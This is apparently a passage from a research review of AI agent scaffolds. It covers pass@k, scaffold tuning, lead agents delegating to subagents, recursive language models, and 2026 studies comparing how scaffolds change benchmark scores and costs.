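Kim and colleagues estimated pass@k for each task from *n* runs, of which *c* succeeded, and then averaged over the tasks:

```
pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*, so the fraction is the chance that all *k* chosen runs failed. With two successes in ten runs, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

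They tuned scaffolds with Meta-Harness, a system in which a coding agent reads the code, scores and records of earlier scaffolds, diagnoses failures and proposes new versions. The coding agent was Claude Opus 5. The researchers then compared the tuned scaffold with the original, and with the original using a larger model or more reasoning effort.

On LawBench, a test of matching criminal charges to cases, the tuned scaffold raised GPT-OSS-20B's single-attempt accuracy by 25 points, putting it 16 points ahead of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. The larger model took the lead at 11 attempts, and after 64 it had solved 60% of the tasks, compared with 56% for the smaller model. With the original scaffold, the smaller model had solved 53 of the 100 tasks within 64 attempts. With the tuned one, it solved 49 of those and 7 others, so most of the gain came from solving the same tasks more reliably.

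A scaffold can help a model solve more problems by changing the information the model receives. One HotpotQA question was about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold used its second search to restate the question and never found the right page in 128 runs. The tuned scaffold searched for a name it had just found, reached the page in 125 runs and answered correctly in 122. On the hardest tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, tuning the scaffold raised the share solved within 128 attempts from 82.5% to between 88.9% and 92.1%.

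Tuning did less for the hardest HotpotQA questions. The original scaffold solved 70.7% of them within 128 attempts, two tuned versions solved between 70.7% and 73.2%, and a larger model in the original scaffold solved 78.0%. Tuning specifically for hard questions made successful attempts more frequent but did not increase the number of questions solved. These percentages imply a set of about 41 questions, so the larger model solved two more than the best tuned version.

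Better reliability helps a user who takes the first answer, even if the scaffold solves no new tasks. Pass@k matters more when a program can recognise a correct answer among many, or when developers want to train on successful runs. It also matters for systems that improve themselves, because the next round can build on a success at a previously unsolved task.

A tuned scaffold can also keep rules that suit only the tasks it was tuned on. Kim and colleagues reused the scaffold tuned partly on LawBench for three new classification tasks, and its pass@64 was 6 to 11 points lower than the original scaffold's on all three. Its code chose a prompt based on the number and length of the possible labels. For Banking77, a set of customer questions with exactly one correct label each, this rule selected a prompt that allowed several labels, which legal cases with several charges require. The message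 "I need a new card and I live in the United States" received two labels, so the answer counted as wrong.

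## Copies of a model that delegate to one another, 2025 to 2026

Strong models finished writing the scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini before it received any test questions. A model can also organise other runs during a task by writing instructions for them and reading their reports. METR's GPT-4 agents could start subagents in 2023, and by mid-2025 Anthropic's research and coding products did the same. These systems resemble the composite in iterated amplification, except that a model takes the person's place.

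### How a lead agent delegates

To the scaffold, a subagent is usually just another tool. Delegation takes four steps:

1. The model in charge, called the lead agent or orchestrator, makes a tool call containing a brief, which is a written description of the subtask.
2. The scaffold starts a new run of the same model or a cheaper one. The new context holds the brief, some standing instructions and a set of tools, but normally none of the lead agent's conversation.
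3. The subagent runs its own agent loop, searching or reading files for as many calls as it needs.
4. The scaffold returns the subagent's final report to the lead agent as the result of the tool call. The subagent's searches and dead ends never enter the lead agent's context.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a system from June 2025 that answers questions by searching the web. The lead agent first saves its plan outside the context, because the scaffold cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. It then starts three to five subagents at once, reads their reports and decides whether to start more. A final agent matches the claims in the finished answer to their sources.

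The brief has to contain everything the subagent needs to know. Early lead agents wrote briefs as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's searches on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic now has the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits to the subtask. The lead agent's prompt also includes guidance on how many subagents to use, because early lead agents sometimes started 50 for a simple question. Subagents can't coordinate with one another, and the lead agent can't redirect a subagent that is already running.

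Other scaffolds also use several calls or copies, but they divide the work differently.

| Arrangement | Who decides how to divide the work | What each copy does |
|---|---|---|
| Voting, as in self-consistency | Nobody, since the task stays whole | Answers the full question alone, after which a program counts the answers |
| Debate | The rules of the debate | Argues about the same question and responds to the other copies |
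| Fixed pipeline, as in Agentless | The developer, in advance | Carries out one set step |
| Delegation | The lead agent, during the task | Carries out a subtask that the lead agent has described |

### A ten-million-token archive

Suppose a hospital has an archive of 10 million tokens, ten times what Anthropic's larger models of mid-2026 can take in at once. The scaffold cuts it into 100 pieces of 100,000 tokens and gives each piece to a subagent, which returns a report of 1,000 tokens. The lead agent then reads

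```
100 × 1,000 = 100,000 tokens
```

or 1% of the archive. This works well for a question such as when the hospital first used penicillin. The answer is in one or two pieces, and any subagent that reads it will recognise it.

Suppose the question is whether any manager had a personal interest in a supplier. Piece 12 contains thousands of invoices, including one for beds from Marlow Ltd. Piece 71 contains hundreds of staff files, and one mentions that the finance manager's husband runs Marlow Ltd. Together these facts answer the question. But the invoice looks like an ordinary purchase to the subagent reading piece 12, and the subagent reading piece 71 has no information that Marlow Ltd is a supplier. If each subagent is no more likely to report its fact than anything else in its piece, each fact has about a 1% chance of getting into a report, and both reach the lead agent about once in 10,000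 attempts.

More reading can solve the problem, but it takes many more tokens. There are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs of pieces, and reading every pair together would take 990 million tokens. If just one of the facts reaches the lead agent, the lead agent can send all the subagents a query about Marlow Ltd, but they would then have to read the archive a second time.

A solution that uses less compute is to have every subagent list all the suppliers and relatives' businesses in its piece, and have ordinary code look for names that appear on both lists. The lists can be long because the lead agent doesn't have to read them. However, the lead agent has to specify in advance which kinds of fact to compare. The relevant kinds are fairly clear for conflicts of interest, but not for a question such as why infections rose in 1987.

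### Recursive language models

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, built a scaffold that stores the user's input as a variable in a Python session rather than putting the full text into the model's context. The scaffold tells the model only how long the text is, how it begins and how to reach the rest. The model writes code that searches the text, cuts it up, calls another model on the pieces and stores the results in further variables. The model sees only a shortened version of anything the code prints. The final answer can be a variable too, so it can be longer than the model could write in one run.

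An ordinary lead agent has to write out a brief for each subagent, which limits it to a modest number of them. A recursive language model can instead call a model inside a loop, once for every line of the input or every pair of lines.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 as the main model and the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the calls inside the code. BrowseComp-Plus contains questions whose answers are spread across several documents in a set of 1,000. OOLONG requires the model to classify nearly every entry in a long list and count the results, and OOLONG-Pairs requires it to find all the pairs of entries that meet some condition. The scores are percentages of correct answers, except on OOLONG-Pairs, where wrong pairs also lower the score.

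| System | BrowseComp-Plus (6 to 11 million tokens) | OOLONG (131,000 tokens) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Repeated compaction | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, a coding agent, with the input in a file | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive scaffold without further model calls | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive scaffold, one level of calls | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
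| Recursive scaffold, up to three levels | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On BrowseComp-Plus, nearly all the benefit came from keeping the documents outside the context. A coding agent that could search a file did slightly better than the recursive scaffold, and calling further models added only about three points. As with the question about penicillin, a good search finds the few documents that matter.

Delegation helped much more on OOLONG-Pairs, which has the same structure as the Marlow Ltd problem. Without delegation, GPT-5 scored almost nothing, even though the input easily fit in its context window. Some of the gap reflects the length of the required answers, which a single run may be unable to write out, and the test had only 20 questions. But the score rose with each added level of calls, as one would expect if a model classifies the entries and code then compares them.

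Results were worse with Qwen3-Coder, an open model that is weaker at programming. It scored 23.1 on OOLONG-Pairs with one level of calls and no higher with more levels, because it often wrote faulty code and the errors spread to the calls below.

Results also depended on how the model divided a problem. On LongCoT-Mini, a set of long reasoning problems with interdependent parts, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of the problems alone and 50.6% with the recursive scaffold. But the scaffold lowered its score on the mathematics problems from 26.0% to 5.6%. When Zhang and colleagues added hints on how to break the problems down, the mathematics score rose to 32.0% and the overall score to 65.6%.

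### When more agents help

Anthropic compared its multi-agent research system with a single agent on an internal set of research questions. Claude Opus 4 leading several Claude Sonnet 4 subagents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 working alone. One task was to list every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system divided the companies among its subagents, while the single agent searched for them one at a time and failed.

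The team of agents also used far more computation. By Anthropic's figures, a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. On a related browsing test, token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they use enough tokens to solve the problem. The 90.2% improvement therefore doesn't show that a team beats a single agent that uses the same number of tokens.

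Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, and varied how the agents worked together while keeping the tools, prompts and total budget the same. The table shows how two arrangements changed the average success rate relative to a single agent. Independent agents worked separately, and the scaffold joined their outputs without taking a vote.

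| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Change with a lead agent | Change with independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (an analyst's research) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Terminal-Bench (system administration and similar jobs) | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (making objects in the game Minecraft) | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |
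| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |

Across all the benchmarks and team arrangements, the average change was −0.3%. The transcripts show why the finance tasks and PlanCraft were at opposite extremes. In the finance tasks, three agents could separately study a company's news, official filings and operations, and a lead agent then combined their findings. In PlanCraft, making a stone wall requires looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall, and each step depends on the one before. The teams used up their budget on messages after assigning one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although a single agent could look up the recipe instantly and could already see the inventory.

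Coordination gets more expensive as a team grows. Kim, Gu and colleagues fitted this formula to the number of turns that *n* agents take:

```
turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724
```

The formula gives about 157 turns for ten agents, compared with an average of 7.2 for a single agent. Most of the tests used only three or four agents, so the exact figure for ten means little, but under a fixed budget each agent in a large team can do very little thinking. Other researchers have also found that gains level off or reverse as teams grow, which *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) attributes to repetitive outputs, too little variety among the agents and the overhead of coordinating them.

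The paper's rule of thumb is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The benchmarks above that line fit the rule reasonably well. Among those below it, only the finance tasks gained much from a lead agent, so a low starting score doesn't guarantee an improvement. The two programming benchmarks used only 20 tasks each. A statistical model based on the results picked the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations held back for testing, but it could not reliably predict success rates on an unfamiliar kind of task.

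The paper also reports that errors grow 17.2-fold among independent agents but 4.4-fold under a lead agent. These figures are estimates of wasted work based on token counts. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents, and the estimates did not significantly predict performance.

All the models in these tests are at least a year old. If the 45% rule holds, teams will help stronger models less on the same tasks and will be most useful on harder or larger ones.

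### A search with 950 agents

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the result of a much larger search. Biologists first noticed CRISPR, the basis of a widely used gene-editing method, as an odd repeating pattern in bacterial DNA. About 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching DNA databases for other unusual systems. They found 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026). One agent noticed repeats in the DNA just by reading the sequence, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*.

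Anthropic wrote that Claude had worked "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputed this. He called the result essentially the same as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, according to CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026). He did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

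The dispute affects how much credit the delegation deserves. A database search is easy to divide among agents, because each can examine different enzymes without knowing what the others have found. Deciding which enzymes to search and what counts as unusual is harder. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, reports that researchers prompted the agents, and prompts can vary in how much guidance they give on those decisions.

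### The case against several agents

In June 2025, one day before Anthropic described its research system, Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, advised engineers not to build multi-agent systems. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) imagines a lead agent that has to copy the mobile game Flappy Bird. The lead agent asks one subagent for a moving background with green pipes and another for a bird that moves up and down. The first produces scenery in the style of Super Mario, the second produces a bird that doesn't match it, and the lead agent has to combine the two.

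Sending the original request to both subagents would help, but not enough, because each would still make many small choices about style and behaviour that the request doesn't settle, without seeing the other's choices. Yan drew two principles from this. The first is that agents should share their full history, not just single messages. The second is that every action involves unstated decisions, so agents that act separately will make conflicting ones. The safest design is therefore one agent that does everything in order, with a second model to compress its history when necessary. Yan noted that Claude Code's subagents at the time mostly answered questions and did not write code.

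Anthropic partly agreed in its post, calling most coding a poor fit for teams of agents. Searching suits delegation better than writing because two subagents that read the same page don't interfere with each other. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) had doubted that using several agents was worth the trouble, but declared himself "sold" after reading the post.

Ten months later, *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) reported that Cognition now used several agents, usually with only one of them writing code. The most successful of the others is a reviewer, which finds an average of two bugs in each change that Devin proposes, about 58% of them severe. The reviewer works best when it shares no context with the writer, which goes against Yan's first principle. Yan explains that a short context makes the model sharper, and that the reviewer has to work out the purpose of the code from the code itself.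 These are the company's own figures, and they don't show how many of the bugs Devin would have found by checking its work in a single run. According to R&D World, Anthropic's Claude Science has a similar reviewer, which checks citations and calculations before the user sees them.

Devin can also manage other Devins on larger jobs, such as a change that affects a dozen services. Yan found that managers gave overly detailed instructions about code they had little context on, and wrote as if their subagents shared the context they did have. Yan still considers loosely organised swarms of agents "mostly a distraction", and lists as an open problem how a subagent can pass on a discovery that should change what the others are doing, which the hospital's lead agent also faced. The objection to several agents writing at once has therefore weakened, but Cognition has answered it mostly by avoiding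 that arrangement.

### Is amplification a form of scaffolding?

A lead agent with subagents looks much like Amplifyᴴ(X), in which Christiano and colleagues combine a person H with several copies of a model X. The two systems differ in four ways.

| | Iterated amplification | Lead agent and subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Who divides the task | A person, then a model trained to imitate that person | The lead agent, guided by the developers' prompt |
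| Where the goal comes from | The person's judgment of what makes a good answer | A user's request, as the lead agent interprets it |
| What happens to the answers | X trains on them and later answers alone | The user receives them, and the weights usually stay the same |
| What the system is for | Training AI on tasks that nobody can judge unaided | Better or faster answers |

The third difference is becoming less sharp. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on 1,000 selected runs of a larger model in the recursive scaffold, and its scores improved by a median of 28%. But they trained it to use the scaffold better, and it still needs the scaffold to do the task. In iterated amplification, X has to learn to do the task without H or the other copies, which was hard for the students that Gai and colleagues trained on a tree of 85 calls.

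Amplifyᴴ(X) is a scaffold because it organises a model's calls from outside its weights, with a person as one of its parts. In the 2018 experiments, a hand-written algorithm replaced the person, which left an ordinary program that called a model several times. *Iterated* amplification is not itself scaffolding, because it trains X on the scaffold's answers and so changes the weights.

The amplification step is a scaffold, so the experiments with subagents provide evidence about one of its assumptions, that several copies of a model can outperform one. Anthropic's comparison is closer to amplification, which also lets the composite use more computation than a single copy. Results on the finance tasks and OOLONG-Pairs support the assumption, but those on PlanCraft do not. A team with a larger budget might have done better on PlanCraft.

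They are not evidence that a composite would supervise a model well. Christiano put a person in charge so that the answers would reflect that person's judgment at every step. A lead agent divides the work as it was trained to, and any misreading of the goal passes into all the instructions it gives the other agents. A company could train its next model on its research agents' reports, then repeat the process with the new model. That would closely follow the 2018 procedure, except that a model would replace H, so no person would have chosen how to divide the questions or combine the answers.

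## Experiments that change the scaffold and keep the model, 2026

Kim, Gu and colleagues kept the model, tools and budget the same while changing how a team of agents worked together. In 2026 other researchers applied the same control to whole scaffolds, and their results seem to conflict. On some tests, switching scaffolds changed a model's score by 28 points or more, while on others it made no more difference than running the same agent twice.

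### Large gaps on GAIA and ARC-AGI-3

GAIA is a set of questions for a general assistant, which require steps such as browsing the web and reading files. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) gave five models 53 questions from the easiest of its three levels and 86 from the next, with three attempts at each. Starace had preregistered the study, which means recording the hypotheses and methods before collecting any data. Each model ran in three scaffolds:

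- a plain ReAct loop;
- a planner-actor-rater design, in which one role plans, another acts and a third reviews the progress;
- a planner-executor design, which writes a complete plan before it uses any tools.

The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points.

| Model | Level 1, without failed requests | Level 2, without failed requests | Level 2, all runs |
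|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The gap was largest for Opus 4.7 on level 2, where it answered 84% of questions correctly in the planner-actor-rater scaffold and 56% in ReAct. Those figures exclude runs that crashed because Anthropic's web-fetching service returned an error the software could not read. Counting the crashes as wrong answers halves the gap to 14 points. The true gap may lie in between, because the crashed runs had all tried to fetch web pages, and the remaining questions may have been easier.

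The ReAct scaffold also had a full web browser instead of a search tool, and it had no text editor. The other two scaffolds had identical tools, and in Starace's statistical model they improved Opus's results by almost the same amount. Some of the 28 points may therefore come from the tools rather than from how the scaffold organised the work. On level 2, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt and planner-executor averaged 6. When a tool call failed, ReAct still reached a correct answer 38% of the time, while the other two did so more than half the time.

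The gap was even larger on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple puzzle games whose rules the agent has to discover by playing. The score compares the number of actions the agent takes with the number people take. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two setups. In the *Standard harness*, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The *Provider Adapter* also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations. The table gives GPT-6 Astra's scores and the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars.

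| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained the difference in July, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the setup also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens.

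The title of Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) overstates the harness's role. GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same two settings and still scored only 38.3%, so Astra's near-perfect result also needed a better model. The gap between scores with the adapter and scores on the standard setup has narrowed only a little since. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter, as Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026*, and 70.3% on the standard setup, according to the ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

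### Coding agents with similar pass rates and different costs

Comparisons of coding agents have mostly found much smaller effects on success. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source agents on 50 command-line tasks, with a 15-minute limit per task.

| Scaffold | Pass rate, Qwen 3.6 Plus | Pass rate, MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task (Qwen, MiniMax) |
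|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000; 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,000; 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,148,000; 1,547,000 |

The pass rates differ by 0 to 8 points for each model, and 8 points is only four tasks. Tokens per solved task differ about 40-fold, but that figure is probably inflated. With Qwen, Goose averaged 18 turns per task and solved 48% of them, which implies

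```
28,142 × 0.48 / 18 ≈ 750 tokens per turn
```

That is too few to hold most coding agents' instructions and tool definitions, let alone a growing conversation. Goose reports only one total, which apparently leaves out much of the text an agent resends on every turn. OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK report tokens in the same way as each other, and their counts differ by a factor of 1.4 with Qwen and 1.8 with MiniMax.

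Each agent also tended to fail in its own way with both models. When Goose was stuck, it usually stopped without committing to a solution. OpenHands-SDK more often submitted a wrong one or ran out of turns, and OpenCode more often ran out of time.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reported a larger test in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a revision of a coding benchmark. They repaired or removed 480 of the original 731 tasks, then ran three open models in three scaffolds on the remaining 642, allowing 50 minutes per task.

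| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The choice of task explained 32% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. Most of the rest was variation between runs on the same task. The number of tokens used per solved task depended on the combination of model and scaffold. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in all three scaffolds.

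*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured how much a score changes when the same agent runs again, which none of the coding comparisons above shows. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified, then repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, an unchanged rerun reversed the outcome of a median 13% of tasks. Changing the scaffold also reversed 13%, and changing the model reversed 26%.

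On the 445 easier tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models, although Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with every call and mini-SWE-agent sends 800. A single run on these tasks can mislead. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three scaffolds finished within 0.2 points of one another in the first run, but mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode in the second. On its own, the second run would have shown a statistically significant difference.

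Liu and Han did find some real effects. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds on the easier tasks, probably because Claude Code asked the model to continue when a response reached the maximum length and OpenCode did not. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks in two separate runs.

Costs varied more than pass rates, but only for some models. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive scaffold cost 8% more than the cheapest on the hardest tasks. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much as OpenCode and succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts, compared with 36 for OpenCode, a difference that could be due to chance. A scaffold with short instructions doesn't always use fewer tokens, because the model may take more steps. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps per task in mini-SWE-agent and 104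 in Claude Code, and mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens of the three scaffolds.

### How the large and small effects fit together

The 0.3% that Dan and colleagues report sounds negligible next to Starace's 28 points, but the two figures use different units. Suppose two scaffolds each make half the attempts, their average pass rate is *p*, and the gap between them is *d*. Each scaffold's pass rate is then *d*/2 from the average, and the scaffold explains this share of the variance:

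```
share = (d/2)² / (p × (1 − p))
```

When *p* is 50%, the share is *d*². A gap of 5.5 points explains 0.055², or 0.3% of the variance. A gap of 28 points, which could decide whether a product is usable, explains only about 8%. Most of the variance in any such test comes from differences between tasks and from luck. In Gringras's safety tests, too, the scaffold explained a tiny share of the variation, even though there was a clear drop under map-reduce.

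Pass rates in Dan and colleagues' test averaged 94%, so the scaffold's 0.3% represents a smaller gap than it would at an average of 50%. Averaged over the three models, Pi solved 92.2% of tasks and OpenCode 95.2%. By the same measure, the model's 2.7% corresponds to a spread of 8.5 points. Two scaffolds averaging 94% could not have differed by 28 points, because even if one had solved every task, the other would have solved 88%.

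Averages also hide effects that point in different directions. Pi was GLM-5.3's best scaffold and Inkling's worst, by 7.5 points.

These differences in measurement do not explain everything, because the gaps on ARC-AGI-3 really are larger than most of those between coding agents. What each scaffold gave the model seems to matter more. The standard ARC setup did not show the model its earlier reasoning, although the games depend on learning from experience. Despite their different interfaces, Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode all let the model read files, run commands and see test results, which covers most of what fixing a bug requires. On this reading, the choice of scaffold matters a lot when one leaves out something the model needs, and only modestly otherwise. OpenCode's failure to continue long responses fits this pattern, since it hurt only a model whose responses often reached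 the length limit.

### Matching scaffolds to models

If models need different things from a scaffold, no single scaffold will be best for all of them. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four scaffolds on three benchmarks. It also tested Claude in Claude Code and GPT in Codex. The table gives pass rates for three of the models on 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, each of which allowed up to eight hours.

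| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | Pi | openJiuwen | Vendor's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 34.9% | 30.2% | 41.3% | 49.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60.3% | 54.0% | 55.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 11.1% | 17.5% | 11.1% | 28.6% | Not tested |

Claude leads GPT by 8 points in OpenHands but trails it by 30 in Pi. The OpenHands lead is only five tasks in a single run, so it may be luck, but the 38-point swing between the two scaffolds is much less likely to be chance.

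Li and colleagues read the transcripts to find out what went wrong, and found that the models usually corrected a mistake once the scaffold reported it in a form they could use. Pi sets no time limit on commands by default. On two of the benchmarks, 34 runs in Pi hung on a command that never finished, and the model received no error message. GPT avoided most of these hangs by setting its own time limits. OpenHands ends a run when the agent keeps repeating a failed action. This rule ended 55 runs, and in 48 of them Kimi had repeatedly requested a file edit without supplying the text.

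Kimi scored highest in openJiuwen on all three benchmarks, by 6 to 11 points. Li and colleagues built that agent themselves from a software framework, and on two of the benchmarks it gave the model a reminder of the remaining time before every call. The reminders may have helped, but Kimi also scored highest in openJiuwen on the third benchmark, where the agent gave none.

A vendor's own scaffold was not always the best one for its models, though it might be expected to be, especially if the vendor trained them in it. Claude Code was the best scaffold for Claude on two of the three benchmarks, but Codex was not the best for GPT on any of them. In Liu and Han's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 2 points higher in Claude Code than in the other two scaffolds on the easier tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction. On the hardest tasks, it scored no higher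 in Claude Code.

Spending more did not reliably help either. GPT-6 Astra solved 60.3% of the Terminal-Bench tasks in Pi at $4.66 per task, and 52.4% in DeepSeek Harness at $19.94.

### Whether stronger models gain less

If models learn to do the scaffold's work, a stronger model should gain less from an elaborate scaffold. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenCode with the simpler mini-SWE-agent, using five Qwen and five DeepSeek models. On 300 bug fixes and feature requests from the original SWE-Bench Pro, OpenCode's advantage fell from 6.0 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. With the DeepSeek models, OpenCode hardly helped the weakest, helped the middle ones more, and added only 0.6 points for the strongest.

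The pattern reversed on more open-ended work. In ProgramBench, an agent has to write a whole program from scratch that behaves like an existing one, and only the strongest models consistently did better in OpenCode. On GitTaskBench, a set of 54 varied tasks that involve using existing code, models again benefited only above a certain level of ability. Hu and colleagues suggest that weak models can't make use of a complex scaffold, and that strong ones don't need it for routine repairs.

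The evidence that gains are shrinking is fairly weak, because the difference between 6.0 and 2.7 points on 300 tasks is only about ten tasks. Liu and Han calculated that a single run over 445 tasks can reliably detect only gaps of about 5 points or more.

Hu and colleagues also added parts to mini-SWE-agent one at a time and tested each version on all 200 ProgramBench tasks. The table shows the change in score, with results for two commercial-grade scaffolds at the bottom.

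| Scaffold | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent alone | 42.9 | 45.1 |
| With separate tools for files | +4.6 | +3.5 |
| With subagents designed for this task | +5.9 | +4.5 |
| With context compression | −4.9 | −3.9 |
| With all the added parts | +7.4 | +6.2 |
| OpenCode | +8.8 | +7.3 |
| Claude Code | +9.5 | +7.6 |

Compression cut Qwen3.7-Max's input text by 54%, but probably also removed requirements the agent needed later. Subagents with general roles, such as "architecture design", lowered the scores too. The subagents that helped had jobs specific to ProgramBench, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's, so their benefit may not carry over to other work.

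Starace had predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. With crashed runs excluded, this held for Claude on GAIA's easier level, where the gap fell from 25 points for Haiku to 3 for Opus. On the harder level, Opus had the largest gap. A better scaffold may help most on tasks that the model can solve but often fails, which would explain the results of both studies. As models improve, harder tasks fall into that range. Neither study tested this explanation directly, and the different tools in Starace's ReAct scaffold complicate the comparison.

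The choice of scaffold can make a large difference for small models. In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, Wang and Huang (2026) ran four models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary graphics card, in five scaffolds on 18 tasks that required the agent to produce files. Of 357 usable runs, 127 left none of the required files, and 85 of those ended normally, as if the work were done. Such empty runs made up 6% of the total in Mingbird and 69% in mini-SWE-agent, which many larger models use without trouble.

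Mingbird had the highest average score at every model size. Wang and Huang built it themselves, for small models, so others need to confirm its lead. They expected the benefit to come from six checks that run before the agent may finish, but turning these off made no clear difference to the average score. A simpler rule that stops the model from repeating the same action added 41 points with the smallest model. The data were not enough to tell whether Mingbird's advantage grows or shrinks with model size, partly because some scaffolds failed almost completely with the smallest models and the best ones got full marks on many tasks with the largest.

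### What leaderboards should report

Leaderboards often list results by model name even when each entry used a different scaffold. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* also names the scaffold in its main results. Kimi K3 scored 97.5% in mini-SWE-agent, and GPT-6 Astra scored 96.9% in Codex. That 0.6-point difference doesn't show which model is better, because Kimi K3's scores in Pi and OpenCode differed by 1.7 points.

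Liu and Han cite a 2026 position paper titled *Stop comparing LLM agents without disclosing the harness*. Vats and Golev go further and recommend ranking pairs of model and scaffold, and listing tokens, waiting time and types of failure beside the pass rate.

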